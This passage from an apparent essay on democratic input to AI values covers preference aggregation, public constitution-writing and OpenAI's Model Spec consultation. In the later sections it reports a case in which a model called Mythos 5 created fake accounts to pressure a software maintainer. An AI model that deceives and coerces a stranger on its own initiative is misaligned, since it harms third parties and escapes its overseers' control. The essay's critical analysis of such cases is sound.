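Pooling also hides how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. If 80 per cent of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent each gain 20, the average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so including it does more good than harm. But four out of five comparisons go against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. More comparisons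 wouldn't solve the problem, because people report only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to developers that people disagree, or that they judged the answer by different standards. The researchers tested this on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With ordinary training, the scoring model gave a harmful answer a higher score than a safe one for 25 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers used the low end of each range, this fell to 13 per cent in their best version. Developers still have to decide whose view should prevail when people disagree.

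### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting set of principles, or constitution, shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on Anthropic's.

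OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into changes to the document. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

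The figure of 80 per cent is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences and may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the document. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also said it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the document.

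By Rousseau's standard, this exercise measured something closer to the will of all. Participants ranked answers by their own preferences and didn't review the Model Spec, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether they accepted the changes it based on their rankings. It is harder to say how the exercise does by Estlund's standard. OpenAI's staff considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. This may well have improved the decisions, but it also gave the company the last word. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such exercises help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but a survey provides very little control when the company can set aside its results.

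Models may also influence the public that developers consult. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Taylor's idea that we understand our desires through the evaluative language we share. If millions of people discuss their problems with a chatbot that calls loyalty to a difficult parent "unhealthy", some of them may come to see their own loyalty that way. Monti warns that whoever controls the chatbot's moral vocabulary could dominate people by shaping the terms they use to think about what they want. A developer that later asked those people about its model's values might hear its own views repeated. Schools and newspapers influence voters too, and we don't conclude that elections are worthless, partly because voters usually hear from several of them.

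### Rules for what nobody foresaw

Even with an excellent process, the public couldn't have voted on what Mythos 5 did, because no one would have thought to ask whether a model may create fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The public could have adopted a general rule against deceiving strangers, which would cover the case. But Mythos 5 could already identify the attack as harmful when asked, and this didn't stop it, so a rule that everyone consents to can still fail to control a model's behaviour.

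A political process can, however, decide in advance what happens when something unexpected goes wrong. Parliaments don't foresee every plane crash, but they can decide who investigates crashes, who may ground an aircraft, and who compensates the families. For AI, the process could require developers to keep records, give an independent body access to them, and set up a fund for victims. Somebody would then have to explain unforeseen conduct and remedy the harm, and in that sense the process could answer for it. This would also help people who had no say in the model's values, as long as they could bring a claim.

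Something can be both an agent and the outcome of a political process, though Dai presents her proposal as an alternative to treating AI as an agent. For example, a parliament may create a central bank and tell it to keep inflation at 2 per cent. The bank's goal comes from politics, but the bank still meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency when it sees prices rising too fast and raises interest rates. If it misses the target, we can ask whether the bank made a mistake, parliament chose the wrong target, or both.

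A public vote might settle that an LLM agent should never deceive people, but to find out whether it follows that rule, investigators have to ask what it represents and what it is trying to achieve. Dai says that her proposals are compatible with either view of human agency, and that the important thing is to avoid starting from the AI system's agency. That is good advice when a company blames its software for a decision its managers made, but less useful when investigators are trying to work out why a model attacked a stranger without being told to.
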